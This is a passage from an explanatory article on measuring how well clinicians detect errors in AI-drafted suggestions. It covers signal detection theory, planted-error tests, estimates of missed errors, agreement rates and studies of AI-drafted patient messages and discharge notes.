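This is the reviewer's sensitivity, the distance between the two curves. If it is 0, she can't tell wrong suggestions from right ones at all. The threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves is t − d′/2, which works out as

c = −[z(D) + z(F)] / 2

Her response tendency, c, is positive when she is reluctant to reject suggestions, negative when she rejects them readily, and 0 when she leans neither way.

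| Reviewer | D | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.70 |
| Second | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |
| First, with a lower threshold | 90% | 27% | 1.9 | −0.33 |

For the first reviewer, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.9. For the second, z(40%) is −0.25 and d′ is about 0.5. If the theory's assumptions hold, and each reviewer were shown a right suggestion and a wrong one side by side, the first would pick out the wrong one 91% of the time and the second 64%, compared with 50% by guessing.

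The last row of the table shows that the first reviewer could catch 90% of errors without getting any better at checking, simply by rejecting suggestions on weaker grounds. She would then also reject 27% of correct advice. A hospital that looked only at D would think her checking had improved.

Stanislaw and Todorov give examples of why it matters whether people's thresholds have changed or their ability to detect has. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their threshold changes, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had become less able to see the faults. In 1949, the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that differing thresholds were partly responsible. Radiologists were then told to go through all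 the images with a low threshold and reexamine the positive ones with a high one.

Anyone comparing published values of c should check the sign. *Beyond AI advice* applies the theory to people who receive AI advice but treats accepting the advice as the "yes" response, so its negative values mean a tendency to accept. Some authors also leave out the minus sign in the formula. The encyclopedia entry includes it in one example but omits it in a table of others.

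### Extreme scores and unequal curves

The formulas don't work when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is infinite. Someone who approves everything has D = F = 0%, and someone who rejects everything has D = F = 100%. Most researchers give both a d′ of 0, which makes sense because neither distinguishes wrong suggestions from right ones.

Stanislaw and Todorov describe a correction that can be used when only one rate is extreme. It adds 0.5 to the number of detections and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases of each kind. A clinician who catches 20 of 20 seeded errors and rejects 1 of 20 clean cases would get adjusted rates of 97.6% and 7.1%, and a d′ of about 3.4. The correction makes it possible to calculate d′, but doesn't show how well she would catch harder errors. The encyclopedia points out that when many people score 0% or 100%, it is better to fix the test,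 which may be too easy or too short.

The assumption that both curves are equally wide is also doubtful. Wrong suggestions range from a tenfold overdose that almost any doctor would spot to a missing allergy that hardly anyone would, so their curve may well be wider. In that case, d′ will change when a reviewer moves her threshold, even if her ability stays the same. Accept-or-reject answers can't show whether this is happening, but researchers can find out by asking reviewers to rate how sure they are that each suggestion is wrong, say from 1 to 6, and calculating D and F at each cutoff. For a hospital, d′ is best used as a supplement to D and F, which are meaningful to clinicians and don't depend on the shape of a curve.

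### How cautious a reviewer should be

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the standard result that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, how sensitive the observer is, and the harms and benefits of each outcome. A neutral threshold (c = 0) is therefore not always the right goal. When 3% of suggestions are wrong, there are about 32 right ones for every wrong one, so c = 0 is best only if letting an error through does about 32 times as much harm as a false alarm.

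The first reviewer's threshold, with c = 0.70, would be about right if a missed error were nine times as harmful as a false alarm. This may be reasonable for a mistake in an appointment time. For a dose of apixaban, where a false alarm leads to a phone call to the pharmacist and a missed error could cause a hemorrhage, the ratio might be 100 to 1. Her best threshold would then catch 94% of errors but also reject 36% of correct doses. Nobody would want to work that way for long, which is a good reason to raise her sensitivity instead of moving her threshold, for example by putting the current medication list next to the draft.

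The frequency of errors also affects the test. If half the test cases contain errors and clinicians realise it, they may sensibly lower their thresholds, and their D will be higher than in ordinary work.

### Applying the theory to human oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that human oversight of AI can be effective only if people reliably detect errors. They propose signal detection theory for studying what helps or hinders this. They define sensitivity as how well people detect errors, and response bias as their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one.

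The theory divides the usual explanations for poor oversight into low sensitivity and a high threshold for overriding. A doctor who can't see the medication list, or doesn't know the right dose, has low sensitivity. A doctor for whom an override means extra work and legal risk, like the endocrinologist in the thyroid case, has a reason to raise her threshold. Both will let errors through, but more training might help the first and probably not the second.

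*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that a threshold can move without a change in accuracy. In the experiment, 290 people recruited online saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without extra help in judging them. Another group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation, and a control group had no AI. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But the three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence than the control group to say that the theme was present, while the group that only explored the evidence did not differ detectably from the control group. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold.

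Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias and consider it a threat to oversight. The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. Without AI, participants were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral, which is not obviously worse. More importantly, d′ and c describe how participants detected themes, which was their task. Someone who becomes more willing to report a theme has not necessarily become more willing to accept bad advice, because the AI can also be wrong by saying that no theme is present. A measure of oversight has to treat the AI's error as the thing to be detected, as D and F do.

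### When right and wrong are in dispute

The theory requires a correct answer for every case. Some mistakes are clear, such as a drug name that the software copied from another patient's chart. But doctors often disagree about whether to give antibiotics for a borderline infection, or whether a frail patient should take a blood thinner. In the Nairobi study, pairs of physicians who graded the same visit reached only fair agreement on whether it contained an error. If a hospital planted a debatable recommendation and counted every acceptance as a miss, D would partly measure whether its clinicians agreed with the test designers.

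Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the theory to unfair outputs, but acknowledge that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a risk score of 20% corresponds to a 20% risk for both men and women, but the score misses a larger share of the women who fall ill. A reviewer who objects to the score has detected an error if the standard is equal miss rates, but has raised a false alarm if the standard is that scores mean the same thing in both groups. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. A better test would therefore not remove the need to choose one. Fairness can also be a property of many decisions taken together, in which case no single suggestion contains the error and a clinician reviewing one patient at a time cannot detect it.

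A hospital can avoid most of these problems by planting only suggestions that a panel of experts agrees are wrong. But D then doesn't measure how clinicians handle contested advice, which may be where they most need to think for themselves.

### Estimating the errors that nobody noticed

Seeded errors can also help to estimate how many of the software's own errors got past the clinicians. The method comes from software testing. As *Software Quality* recounts, Harlan Mills of IBM suggested in 1972 that one member of a testing team should secretly insert known faults into a program while the others look for faults of any kind. If the testers find the same share of the real faults as of the inserted ones, then

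natural errors ≈ natural errors caught × (seeded errors / seeded errors caught)

Suppose a hospital plants 40 errors among its AI suggestions and clinicians catch 10 of them. In the same period, they catch 6 errors that the software made on its own. The hospital would estimate that the software made 6 × 40/10 = 24 errors, of which 18 went unnoticed. If the software made 800 suggestions in that time, its error rate (e) would be about 3%, which the hospital could otherwise learn only from an audit.

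The estimate extrapolates further when clinicians catch a smaller share of the seeded errors. Here each natural error they caught stands for four. In an exercise in Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 real ones, which implies 300 real faults, with 81 still in the program. Each real fault found there stands for only about 1.4. If clinicians catch none of the seeded errors, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate a margin of error for Mills's method, and the margin is wide with counts as small as 10 and 6.

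To keep the two counts comparable, the hospital should find natural corrections the same way it finds seeded ones, by comparing drafts with final messages. A count of reports would miss errors that physicians fixed without reporting them. The hospital also has to confirm that each natural catch was an error. If two of the six were false alarms, the estimate falls from 24 natural errors to 16.

The method also assumes that seeded and natural errors are equally easy to find. If the seeded errors are cruder than the real ones, clinicians might catch 25% of the seeded errors but only 10% of the natural ones. Six natural catches would then mean there were 60 natural errors and clinicians missed 54, three times the estimate of 18. If the seeded errors are unusually subtle and clinicians actually catch half the natural ones, they missed only 6, and the estimate is three times too high. Neither problem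 would be visible in the counts, but an audit of even a few hundred suggestions could reveal it if the audited error rate was very different from the estimated one.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumption on software. The experiment used 17 programs that different people had written for the same task, and produced 408 versions, each with one seeded error. Some seeded errors took much longer than others to make a program fail, and the programs' own errors varied widely too. The paper treats this as support for the method. But the experiment measured how long a program ran before it failed, which is a poor guide to how easily a doctor would see a mistake in a draft. The result is more useful as a warning that errors vary greatly in difficulty, so the mix of seeded errors affects the detected-error rate.

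One response is to make a separate estimate for each type of error. Suppose the 40 seeded errors were 20 wrong doses, of which clinicians caught 9, and 20 omissions, of which they caught 1, and that the 6 natural catches were 5 wrong doses and 1 omission. The estimates are then about 11 natural dose errors and 20 natural omissions, or 31 in total instead of 24, with 25 passing unnoticed instead of 18. The total rises because clinicians in this example rarely catch omissions. The estimate for omissions is fragile, because it rests on one seeded catch and one natural one, but it gives the hospital a reason to investigate omissions first.

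No such adjustment covers the kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Test designers plant mistakes that someone has already recognised, which clinicians may therefore find easier to spot. If the software also makes a kind of mistake that neither the designers nor the clinicians know about, it will not appear in either count, so the estimate will leave it out.

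## Reading the two rates together

A hospital can read the agreement rate and the detected-error rate together only if both describe the same work. It should calculate the agreement rate, A, only from ordinary suggestions, the detected-error rate, D, only from suggestions with planted errors, and the false-alarm rate, F, from clean cases. All three should cover the same clinicians, tool, task and period. If A comes from physicians clearing 60 messages on a night shift, and D from volunteers who reviewed ten drafts on a quiet afternoon, a D of 70% can't be used to estimate how often the night-shift physicians catch errors.

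### Keeping planted cases out of the agreement rate

Suppose clinicians follow 970 of 1,000 ordinary suggestions in a month, so A is 97%, and the hospital also plants 100 errors. If clinicians catch 90 of the planted errors and accept 10, a log that combines both kinds of suggestion shows 980 acceptances out of 1,100, or 89.1%. If they catch none, it shows 1,070 out of 1,100, or 97.3%. Combining them therefore understates A by about 8 percentage points for the careful reviewers and slightly overstates it for those who catch nothing.

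The mixed figure also depends on how many errors the hospital plants. If the hospital planted 20 errors instead of 100 and clinicians still caught 90% of them, the figure would be 95.3%. A manager comparing the two months might conclude that clinicians had come to trust the tool more, when the hospital had only planted fewer errors.

The opposite mistake is to count the tool's own errors toward the detected-error rate (D). If clinicians catch 10 of 40 planted errors and also correct 6 that the tool made itself, pooling them gives 16 out of 46, or 35% instead of 25%. The pooled rate is too high because its denominator leaves out the tool's own errors that clinicians missed.

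Even when measured properly, the two rates are averages across physicians. A department with a D of 50% may have ten physicians who each catch half the errors, or five who catch all of them and five who approve everything and catch none.

### Four patterns of agreement and detection

Whether an agreement rate (A) is high depends on the tool's error rate (e). A perfect checker would have an A of 95% with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, but 95% is low for a tool that is wrong 0.5% of the time. The hypothetical departments below combine different error rates with different reviewers, and the last column is calculated from the agreement formula.

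| Department | e | F | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, good checking | 2% | 1% | 90% | 97.2% |
| Accurate tool, poor checking | 2% | 1% | 10% | 98.8% |
| Poor tool, good checking | 20% | 2% | 90% | 80.4% |
| Accurate tool, suspicious reviewers | 2% | 20% | 90% | 78.6% |
| Accurate tool, indiscriminate overrides | 2% | 20% | 20% | 80.0% |

High agreement with high detection usually means that the tool is accurate and clinicians catch its mistakes. But it can also mean that the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones. This is a particular risk if the software can read the clinician's working diagnosis. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial in which a language model reproduced all of the clinician's listed diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after her, and in 3% when it answered first. A clinician will naturally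 agree with a tool that repeats her own mistakes, and she may still catch a planted error because it contradicts what she thinks. The next step is to audit some accepted suggestions and compare any errors in them with the planted ones.

High agreement with low detection suggests rubber-stamp oversight, in which clinicians approve suggestions without stopping the wrong ones. It can also arise because the clinicians don't know enough to recognise the errors, or because the test gave them no way to find the errors. A hospital with this result should find out how comparable clinicians do on the same cases without the AI.

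Low agreement with high detection has two common explanations, and F distinguishes them. In the third row of the table, the tool is wrong a fifth of the time, and clinicians are right to reject so much of its advice. In the fourth, the tool is accurate, but clinicians reject a fifth of its good suggestions. The agreement rates in the two rows differ by less than two points. If F is low, the hospital should audit the tool. If F is high, it should ask clinicians why they reject good suggestions.

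When both agreement and detection are low, a manager may mistake the overrides for independent thinking. The clinicians in the last row reject 20% of suggestions, but they reject right and wrong ones equally often. They may be objecting to the tool's wording, or to a drug that their pharmacy doesn't stock. Sorting a sample of overrides by reason will usually show why. Fixing the wording would raise A, but clinicians would still accept wrong suggestions.

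### One department in numbers

The pair becomes more useful when the hospital also knows the tool's error rate from an audit, because it can then estimate how many wrong suggestions its clinicians accept:

wrong suggestions accepted = number of suggestions × e × (1 − D)

If a department receives 10,000 suggestions and 2% are wrong, clinicians with a D of 10% catch 20 of the 200 wrong suggestions and accept 180. If D rises to 70%, they catch 140 and accept 60. With F at 1% in both cases, the agreement rate falls only from 98.8% to 97.6%. Without better checking, the vendor would have to cut the tool's error rate by two thirds to reduce the number of accepted errors from 180 to 60.

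The count's accuracy depends on the audit's estimate of e. If the audit only narrows e to between 1% and 3%, the department with a D of 10% could have accepted anywhere from 90 to 270 wrong suggestions. The count also weights a misspelled street name the same as a double dose of a blood thinner, so a hospital should calculate it separately for errors that could cause serious harm.

Estimating how many wrong suggestions clinicians accept from the agreement rate instead of D assumes that they follow wrong advice as often as right advice. The estimate is therefore fairly accurate for clinicians who catch almost nothing and poor for those who check well. For the department above, it gives 198 wrong suggestions accepted when D is 10% and 195 when D is 70%, but the real figures are 180 and 60. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*,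 uses a similar method in a simulation, multiplying the AI's failure rate by how often people rely on it overall.

Tajima also tests a version without that assumption. In the main model, a novice working on complex tasks needs a tool that is right about 78% of the time to keep errors below 20%. If she follows wrong advice only half as often as the main model assumes, 52% is enough. These thresholds are illustrative, since the reliance data come from laypeople predicting whether speed daters would want to meet again. But they suggest that how accurate a tool needs to be depends on how well its users catch errors.

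The count of wrong suggestions accepted also leaves out the 98 right suggestions that the department's clinicians reject when F is 1%, whatever the value of D. A full account of the risk to patients would include any harm from those rejections.

### The rubber-stamp argument

Suppose a department's clinicians follow 98.8% of suggestions and catch almost none of the planted errors. The agreement rate shows that the tool's suggestions nearly always take effect, and the detected-error rate suggests that clinicians don't filter out the wrong ones. It seems to follow that their review is oversight in name only. The argument relies on four premises:

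1. The clinicians could have found the planted errors with the information and time they had.
2. The planted errors resemble the tool's real errors.
3. If a clinician had caught an error, the hospital would have recorded it.
4. The estimate of D is precise enough to support the conclusion.

If a hospital plants a wrong dose but gives reviewers no access to the medication list, they can catch the error only by luck, so the test doesn't show whether they check suggestions. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that a person's response to a computer is biased only if contrary evidence was available to them. For example, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may show automation bias if her instruments visibly contradict it, but not if she has no such evidence. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload from automation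 bias.

How much this objection matters depends on whether the test matched ordinary work. If the test hid a medication list that physicians normally have, D is too low and the argument fails. But if physicians never have the list, or have only twenty seconds for each draft, the tool's real errors get through for the same reason as the planted ones. In that case the physicians are not to blame, but their review is no more effective. The fault may lie with the hospital, particularly if its productivity targets reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, a problem that Gaube and colleagues point out.

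Test designers can raise or lower the detected-error rate by choosing which errors to plant. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study outside medicine, experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three, and 55% of those off by four. If the clinicians in the department caught none of the planted errors, the errors may all have been subtle.

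The best reply is to copy mistakes that auditors have found in the tool's output. A hospital without such a collection can plant errors of several sizes and report D for each. If clinicians miss even tenfold overdoses, subtle test cases can't explain the result. If they catch 40% of gross overdoses and no omissions, the argument is much stronger for omissions than for overdoses.

The agreement rate also limits how many of the tool's own errors clinicians can have caught, so it can be used to check D. Suppose D is 70% in the test, but A is 99.5% and an audit puts e at 2%. Clinicians disagreed with only 0.5% of suggestions, so they caught at most a quarter of the tool's errors. Unless the audit is wrong, either the planted errors were easier to catch than the real ones or the clinicians were more alert during the test, and a hospital that looked only at D would overestimate how often clinicians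 catch the tool's errors.

An edit log can miss errors that clinicians catch. A physician who spots the wrong apixaban dose in the AI's draft might phone the patient, give her the right one and close the message, and the log would count the draft as unchanged. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised that the AI was wrong but rarely revised their own ratings, which is sensible because an AI's mistake is no reason to change one's own rating. Counting catches only among revised ratings would have missed most of them.

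Keeping a record of the AI's results can also affect what clinicians do. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, told radiologists in some sessions that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another that they would not. When the AI wrongly flagged an X-ray as abnormal, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan 86.0% of the time if the result stayed on file and 80.5% if it didn't. This small difference is consistent with the suspicion that people are less willing to contradict a machine when someone might later hold the disagreement against them.

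A hospital can address the objection about recording by checking what the patient finally received and asking the clinician soon afterwards what she noticed. The phone call would then count as a catch, but a radiologist's unspoken doubt would not.

A test with few planted errors gives an imprecise detected-error rate. If each catch is independent of the others, clinicians who catch 30% of errors would miss five out of five planted errors about one time in six, but they would miss 40 out of 40 less than once in a million tests. A precise agreement rate can't make up for a small test. An A of 98.8% based on 10,000 suggestions is weak evidence of what clinicians do with the 2% that are wrong.

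### Agreeing with a very accurate tool

A high agreement rate is not by itself cause for alarm, because the tool may be accurate. If one suggestion in 200 is wrong, even a perfect checker has an agreement rate of 99.5%. But the tool's accuracy can't explain a low D in the same way, because D covers only wrong suggestions. A perfect checker has a D of 100% and someone who approves everything has a D of 0%, however often the tool errs.

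A better version of the objection is that high accuracy gives clinicians less reason to check. If checking a draft takes two minutes and one in 200 is wrong, clinicians spend nearly seven hours on checking for each error they could find. They might reasonably decide that their patients would benefit more if they spent those hours on something else. D would then be low for a good reason. However, this argument justifies not checking, so it can't also support the claim that checking protects patients. A hospital that accepts it should stop counting clinician review as a safeguard and decide whether it can tolerate 50 wrong suggestions in every 10,000 without one.

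Clinicians might also keep checking but require stronger evidence before rejecting advice from a tool that is nearly always right, as signal detection theory recommends when errors are rare. This could lower D in uncertain cases, such as a faint shadow on an X-ray. It is a poor explanation when a physician has both apixaban doses in front of her and sends the wrong one.

People also may not adjust their reliance very closely to a tool's accuracy. In the model Tajima fitted to the speed-dating experiments, a ten-percentage-point increase in accuracy raised reliance by only about two points. Clinicians may be more discerning, but a hospital shouldn't assume that its staff agree with a tool because they have worked out how good it is.

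### What clinicians would have done without the AI

A low D may mean that clinicians deferred to the AI's suggestions, or that they would have got those cases wrong anyway. The unaided benchmark, which is how often comparable clinicians get the same cases right without AI suggestions, helps distinguish the two. If unaided clinicians are right 80% of the time and those who see wrong advice are right 30% of the time, deference is the likely cause. If both groups are right 30% of the time, the cause is limited knowledge or limited information in the case.

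When results fall in between, wrong advice causes some of the errors and the rest would have happened without it. If clinicians are right 60% of the time unaided and 30% of the time with wrong advice, the advice raises their error rate from 40% to 70%. Recording their own answers before they see the tool's might reduce the added 30 percentage points. It would do little for the original 40, which call for training, better information or a specialist's opinion.

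The comparison should count right final decisions instead of caught errors, and it has to use the same cases for both groups. Amoei and colleagues propose an audit that illustrates why. A hospital records the unaided clinician's diagnosis and plan, runs the AI on the same information, and compares both with a reference standard. In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, the results are:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
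|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are right in 90.5% of all cases, but in only 60 of the 75 cases (80%) that the AI gets wrong. Some cases are hard for both the clinicians and the AI. A hospital that used 90.5% as its benchmark would expect too much of its clinicians and blame deference for mistakes they would have made alone.

The table also suggests how many mistakes deference adds. In the 75 cases that the AI gets wrong, clinicians working alone make 15 mistakes. If they see the AI's answers and are right only 30% of the time, they make about 52. But the AI could also help with the 80 cases that it gets right and clinicians get wrong alone, so a hospital with this result has reason to change how clinicians use the tool before considering whether to remove it.

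Bernstein and colleagues measured how well radiologists did without AI and used that as a baseline. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, the researchers showed them results that supposedly came from AI programs. The researchers had actually chosen these results themselves and deliberately made 12 of the 90 wrong.

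In four of those 12 cases, the patient had lung cancer and the supposed AI called the X-ray normal. Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers. When shown the wrong result, they missed 20.7% to 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented it. They had shown they could recognise these cancers, so most of the extra misses look like deference to the AI.

In the other eight cases, the patient had no cancer and the supposed AI called the X-ray abnormal. The radiologists ordered an unnecessary scan in 80.5% to 86.0% of these cases, which gives a detection rate of 14% to 20%. That rate alone makes them look closer to rubber-stamping than they probably were, because they had also ordered the scan 51.4% of the time without AI. The wrong advice raised the rate of unnecessary scans by about 30 percentage points, and more than half of the mistakes would probably have happened without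 it.

The study was a small pilot whose analysis covered five radiologists, and the 95% confidence interval for that 51.4% runs from 19% to 82%. All the radiologists did the unaided session first, so anything else that changed over the following months could have affected the comparison. The result for missed cancers is more convincing than the one for unnecessary scans, because the radiologists made so few of those mistakes unaided.

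Some published comparisons can be mistaken for unaided benchmarks. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The 37-point gap combines the harm of bad advice with the help of good advice. If the radiologists would have scored 70% alone, bad advice lowered their score by about 25 points and good advice raised it by about 12. An older study of pilots, recounted by Jovchevski and colleagues, made a more useful comparison. In a simulator, 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist instructed them to, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

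### Ineffective checking and no checking

If the four premises hold, the two rates can support the conclusion that clinicians' checking is ineffective, but they can't establish that clinicians didn't check. A physician who opens the medication list, misreads it and approves the draft has the same D as one who never opened it.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, told such people apart. They trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. To verify a diagnosis, a student had to click on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers warned the students to check every diagnosis before confirming it. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the program stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The researchers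 then asked what the student had looked at and how the readings related to one another.

Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the information they needed. The other five had opened everything, but four of them seemed to have taken in little or none of it. In a log of clicks, all five would appear to have checked completely.

Jovchevski and colleagues define weak automation bias as not consulting readily accessible evidence, and strong automation bias as following the computer despite knowing of contrary evidence. They associate the weak kind with negligence and the strong kind with excessive trust. The four students fit neither description well, since they did check the evidence but apparently didn't realize what it meant.

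An unopened chart is better evidence that a physician didn't check a dose, but the log may be incomplete. The physician may have looked at the medication list on another screen, or a nurse may have read it aloud to her.

Review time has similar limits. Nobody can read a 150-word message in two seconds, so an approval that quick is strong evidence that the physician didn't read the draft. But a long review may only mean that a phone call interrupted the physician. A short review is also ambiguous if the suggestion is simple, since a cardiologist who changed the dose herself last week needs only a moment to see that 5 mg is wrong.

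Average times can hide differences in how people check. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a tool with clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. Overall time stayed stable, but the interaction logs showed that senior clinicians verified the tool's output significantly more actively than junior ones. Reichenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern among students. Those who had seen the aid fail early on opened 97.4% of the information needed to verify its later diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took.

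Comparing how long the same clinician spends on correct and incorrect drafts is more informative. If a physician usually spends 15 seconds on a correct draft and 40 on one with a planted error, something in the incorrect drafts probably made her hesitate, even if she approved them all. If she spends 15 seconds on both, she may have missed the errors, or she may have noticed them at once and let them pass.

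A hospital needs several consistent pieces of evidence to conclude that no check took place. A physician who approves a long message in two seconds, with the chart unopened and no earlier contact with the patient, did not check the dose. If another physician spent 40 seconds with the medication list open and still sent 5 mg, the logs don't show why. Someone has to ask her what she saw on the list, preferably the same day.

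## What clinicians catch when errors are planted

### Replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that closely resembles the apixaban case. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained serious mistakes. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians came from 13 clinical sites. Each reviewed drafts for 18 patient messages and could edit a draft before "sending" it.

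Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one that dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Untreated ketoacidosis can kill within days.

The researchers counted an error as missed if it was still in the reply the physician sent. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. One physician caught all four, but on average the physicians missed about two thirds of them, so the detected-error rate, D, was about 33%.

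The four errors tested different abilities. Physicians could catch the outdated vaccination advice only if they knew the current guidance or looked it up. They could catch the ketoacidosis error without looking anything up, because the case described textbook signs, but only five did. The single figure of 33% combines gaps in knowledge with failures to use knowledge that any primary care physician has.

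The study also shows why counting edited drafts is a poor way to measure checking. For each error, seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent the faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that treated every edited draft as checked would have counted these physicians as careful reviewers.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% (15 physicians) said the drafts were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a patient a reply containing a serious error.

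Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. This is plausible, but the experiment can't test it because every physician saw the same mix of good and bad drafts. The experiment also had no unaided benchmark, so we can't tell how many of the misses the drafts caused. The 14 other drafts could have served as clean cases, but the reported results cover only the four faulty ones. They give D without a false-alarm rate, F, so they don't show whether the physician who caught every error was perceptive or simply rewrote most of the drafts she saw.

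### Discharge summaries

Clinicians did better with some errors in an October 2026 trial in a working pediatric emergency department. The trial, described in the preprint *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI-drafted documents.

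In this trial, the researchers counted mistakes that the model had made by itself and checked which ones the clinicians had removed, so the results are detection rates for natural errors, not planted ones.

| Type of error | Errors in the drafts | Removed or corrected by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Statement without support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) |

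Clinical notes contain many abbreviations with several meanings. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate, so a model that expands it has to choose one. If a model invents an injection given to a child, the clinician who supposedly gave it will probably remember that she didn't. A wrong expansion is harder to spot because the original record does have an abbreviation there, and the wrong meaning reads as naturally as the right one.

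The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%). They reviewed the drafts thoroughly for unsupported statements but let 16 of 22 wrong expansions through, so the edit rate alone could have misled a manager about how thorough their review was.

It is less clear how much these misses mattered. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in either group's final records as seriously consequential. Clinicians may have skimmed over wrong expansions partly because little depended on them. But 58 AI-drafted documents are too few to rule out rare serious errors. Even if 5% of such documents contained a serious error, a sample of 58 would include none of them about one time in 20.

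A simulation in Seoul produced the most favorable result for clinician review. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, asked six emergency physicians to write discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand and then, after an hour's break, to edit AI drafts for the same cases. The researchers audited the drafts and found one invention, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

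Five out of six is 83%, close to the figure for unsupported statements in the pediatric trial. On its own, the estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one error and six people. A 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to nearly 100%, and it doesn't account for the possibility that another fabrication would have been harder to spot.

The physicians in Seoul took a median of 32 seconds per note with the AI draft, compared with 69.5 seconds by hand, so a short review can be enough to catch an invented procedure. However, they had written up the same patient by hand about an hour earlier and already knew what the note should contain. This made their task easier than that of the physicians in Biro's study, who had to review a stranger's message. The Seoul test is still somewhat realistic, because an emergency physician who reviews a discharge note has usually treated the patient that day.

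Six of the 50 drafts also left something out. Song and colleagues found that 21 of the 36 notes physicians had written by hand left out the same item, and they infer that the items were not very important. Physicians working alone therefore included the item in 42% of notes, which provides an unaided benchmark. Measuring the effect of review would require comparing this figure with the share of AI-assisted notes in which physicians put the item back, but the audit tracked corrections only for the invented procedure.

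The Seoul study also offers weak evidence of false alarms. Three other emergency physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how they had been written. The average correctness scores were 4.45 for the unedited AI drafts, 4.38 for the edited versions and 4.20 for the handwritten notes. Editing seems to have made the drafts slightly less correct, perhaps because physicians removed or changed some accurate details along with the inaccurate ones. The difference was small, the raters agreed poorly about correctness, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when Song and colleagues used only each rater's first assessment of a case. Still, studies that track only errors can't detect this kind of damage.

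### Speech-recognition notes before large language models

Hospitals had doctors check machine-written text long before language models could draft it. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied 217 notes that doctors at two American health organizations dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared every version of the note with it. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

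| Version of the note | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition software | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor signed | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

*For the record* cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but transcriptionists, whose job was to correct the text, made most of that difference. They removed 427 of the 468 errors (91%), and doctors then removed about half of the remaining 41. A hospital that replaces the transcriptionist with a language model and keeps only the doctor's sign-off can't expect the same reduction in errors.

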